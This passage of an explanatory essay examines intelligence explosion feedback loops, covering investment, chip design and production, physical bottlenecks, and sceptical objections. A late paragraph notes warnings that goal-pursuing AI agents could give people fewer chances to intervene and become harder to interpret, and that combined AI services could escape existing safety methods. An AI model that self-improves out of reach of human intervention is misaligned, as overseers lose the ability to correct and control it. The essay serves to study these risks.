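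This is probably an overestimate. It attributes all revenue growth to better models, though some came from customers who had only just heard of the products. It also assumes that companies can buy more chips without driving up the price, which is reasonable for one company but not for the whole industry. Still, it suggests that the loop through customers could matter as much as the loop inside the laboratory.

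Construction is the physical step that sets the loop's pace. A company can raise money in weeks, but a large data centre and its power supply usually take a year or more to build. Investors can speed up the loop by paying before the revenue arrives, and Cunningham and colleagues note that investors already finance most of AI companies' spending. This also makes the loop fragile, since investors may lose confidence while the models are still improving.

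The same loop could run through the whole economy, with AI raising output and some of that output going into more AI. So far the loop is weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

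### Three kinds of explosion

Buying more chips does not make chips any better or faster to produce, but AI could eventually help with that too. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three loops:

| Loop | What AI does | Physical step that sets the pace | Chance that it keeps accelerating by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms and training data | Training a new model, about three months | 50% | A trillionfold |
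| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Updating factories and making enough new chips, many months | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Building a factory, years | 80% | 100,000-fold |

The last column gives the possible increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) before reaching physical limits. The chances assume that AI does all the work in the loop and that people do not obstruct it with regulation or war. Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough.

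A software explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. The chances of acceleration rise to 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. Only the software explosion is possible on fixed hardware, so the objection that AI research needs more compute would not rule out the other two, even if it were entirely correct.

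The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because robots can build robots. Doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more, as long as raw materials last, and any improvement in their design speeds up growth further. Davidson and colleagues point out that a population of fruit flies can double in about a day, so small brains can be copied that quickly. They concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that chips may take longer to make.

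An explosion that starts slowly can still become fast. Suppose each round of growth requires a new generation of factories. If the first generation takes three years to build and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, ten rounds take about 13 years instead of 30, well within the decades that Chalmers allows. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, a full-stack explosion begins at the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and ends with effective compute doubling every few months or faster.

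### Slower, more visible and still possible

If an intelligence explosion needs contact with the outside world, it has to wait for things like training runs on new chips, factory construction or clinical trials. Silver and Sutton think that the time physical experience takes "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. Such an explosion would also be harder to hide, because factories and power stations need land, permits and workers.

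More people would also have a say. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power with whoever owns the chips and the best algorithms, perhaps a single American company. An AI-technology explosion would also depend on chipmaking countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a full-stack explosion on mining, construction and energy in many countries. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

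People who expect a fast explosion can reply that a slower one may still be very fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can replace human researchers, even with no software feedback loop and no further growth in computing power. Progress in one feedback loop can also speed up another. In Davidson and colleagues' fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting systems then find ways to shorten the delays in making chips. The physical world would still limit the pace of the later stages, but much less than it does today.

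Visibility also offers limited protection. Companies are already building data centres rapidly, so observers could not infer from more construction that an explosion had begun. They also cannot tell from a building what the models inside it can do, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's acceleration. Silver and Sutton themselves warn that agents pursuing long-term goals in the world would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret. Schneider adds that separate companies' AI services might combine into larger systems that nobody designed and that existing safety methods do not cover.

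Sceptics have the opposite complaint, that calling an explosion "still possible" concedes too much. A delay can turn into a stop if investors withdraw, voters refuse new power lines or the economy grows too slowly to pay for the next generation of chips. The 90% chance for a full-stack explosion leaves out human obstacles, which are what many sceptics have in mind. That is a good reason not to read the 90% as a forecast, but an explosion could still happen, since people can remove these obstacles if they want the result badly enough.

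A sceptic might also say that a process involving mines, factories and billions of customers is ordinary economic growth, or Heylighen's Global Brain, and should not count as machines improving themselves. This objection is fair as long as people do essential work in every round. It becomes less convincing as machines take over that work, and in a full-stack explosion they would do all of it, including the construction. Good allowed his machine to acquire new equipment, and his argument does not require this to happen entirely inside a computer.

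Some institutions that could slow this down would not want to. Davidson and colleagues think that countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation, such as China and Saudi Arabia, might be especially well placed for a full-stack explosion, and that authoritarian governments may have an advantage over democratic ones. If a town refuses a data centre, the developer might therefore just build it elsewhere.
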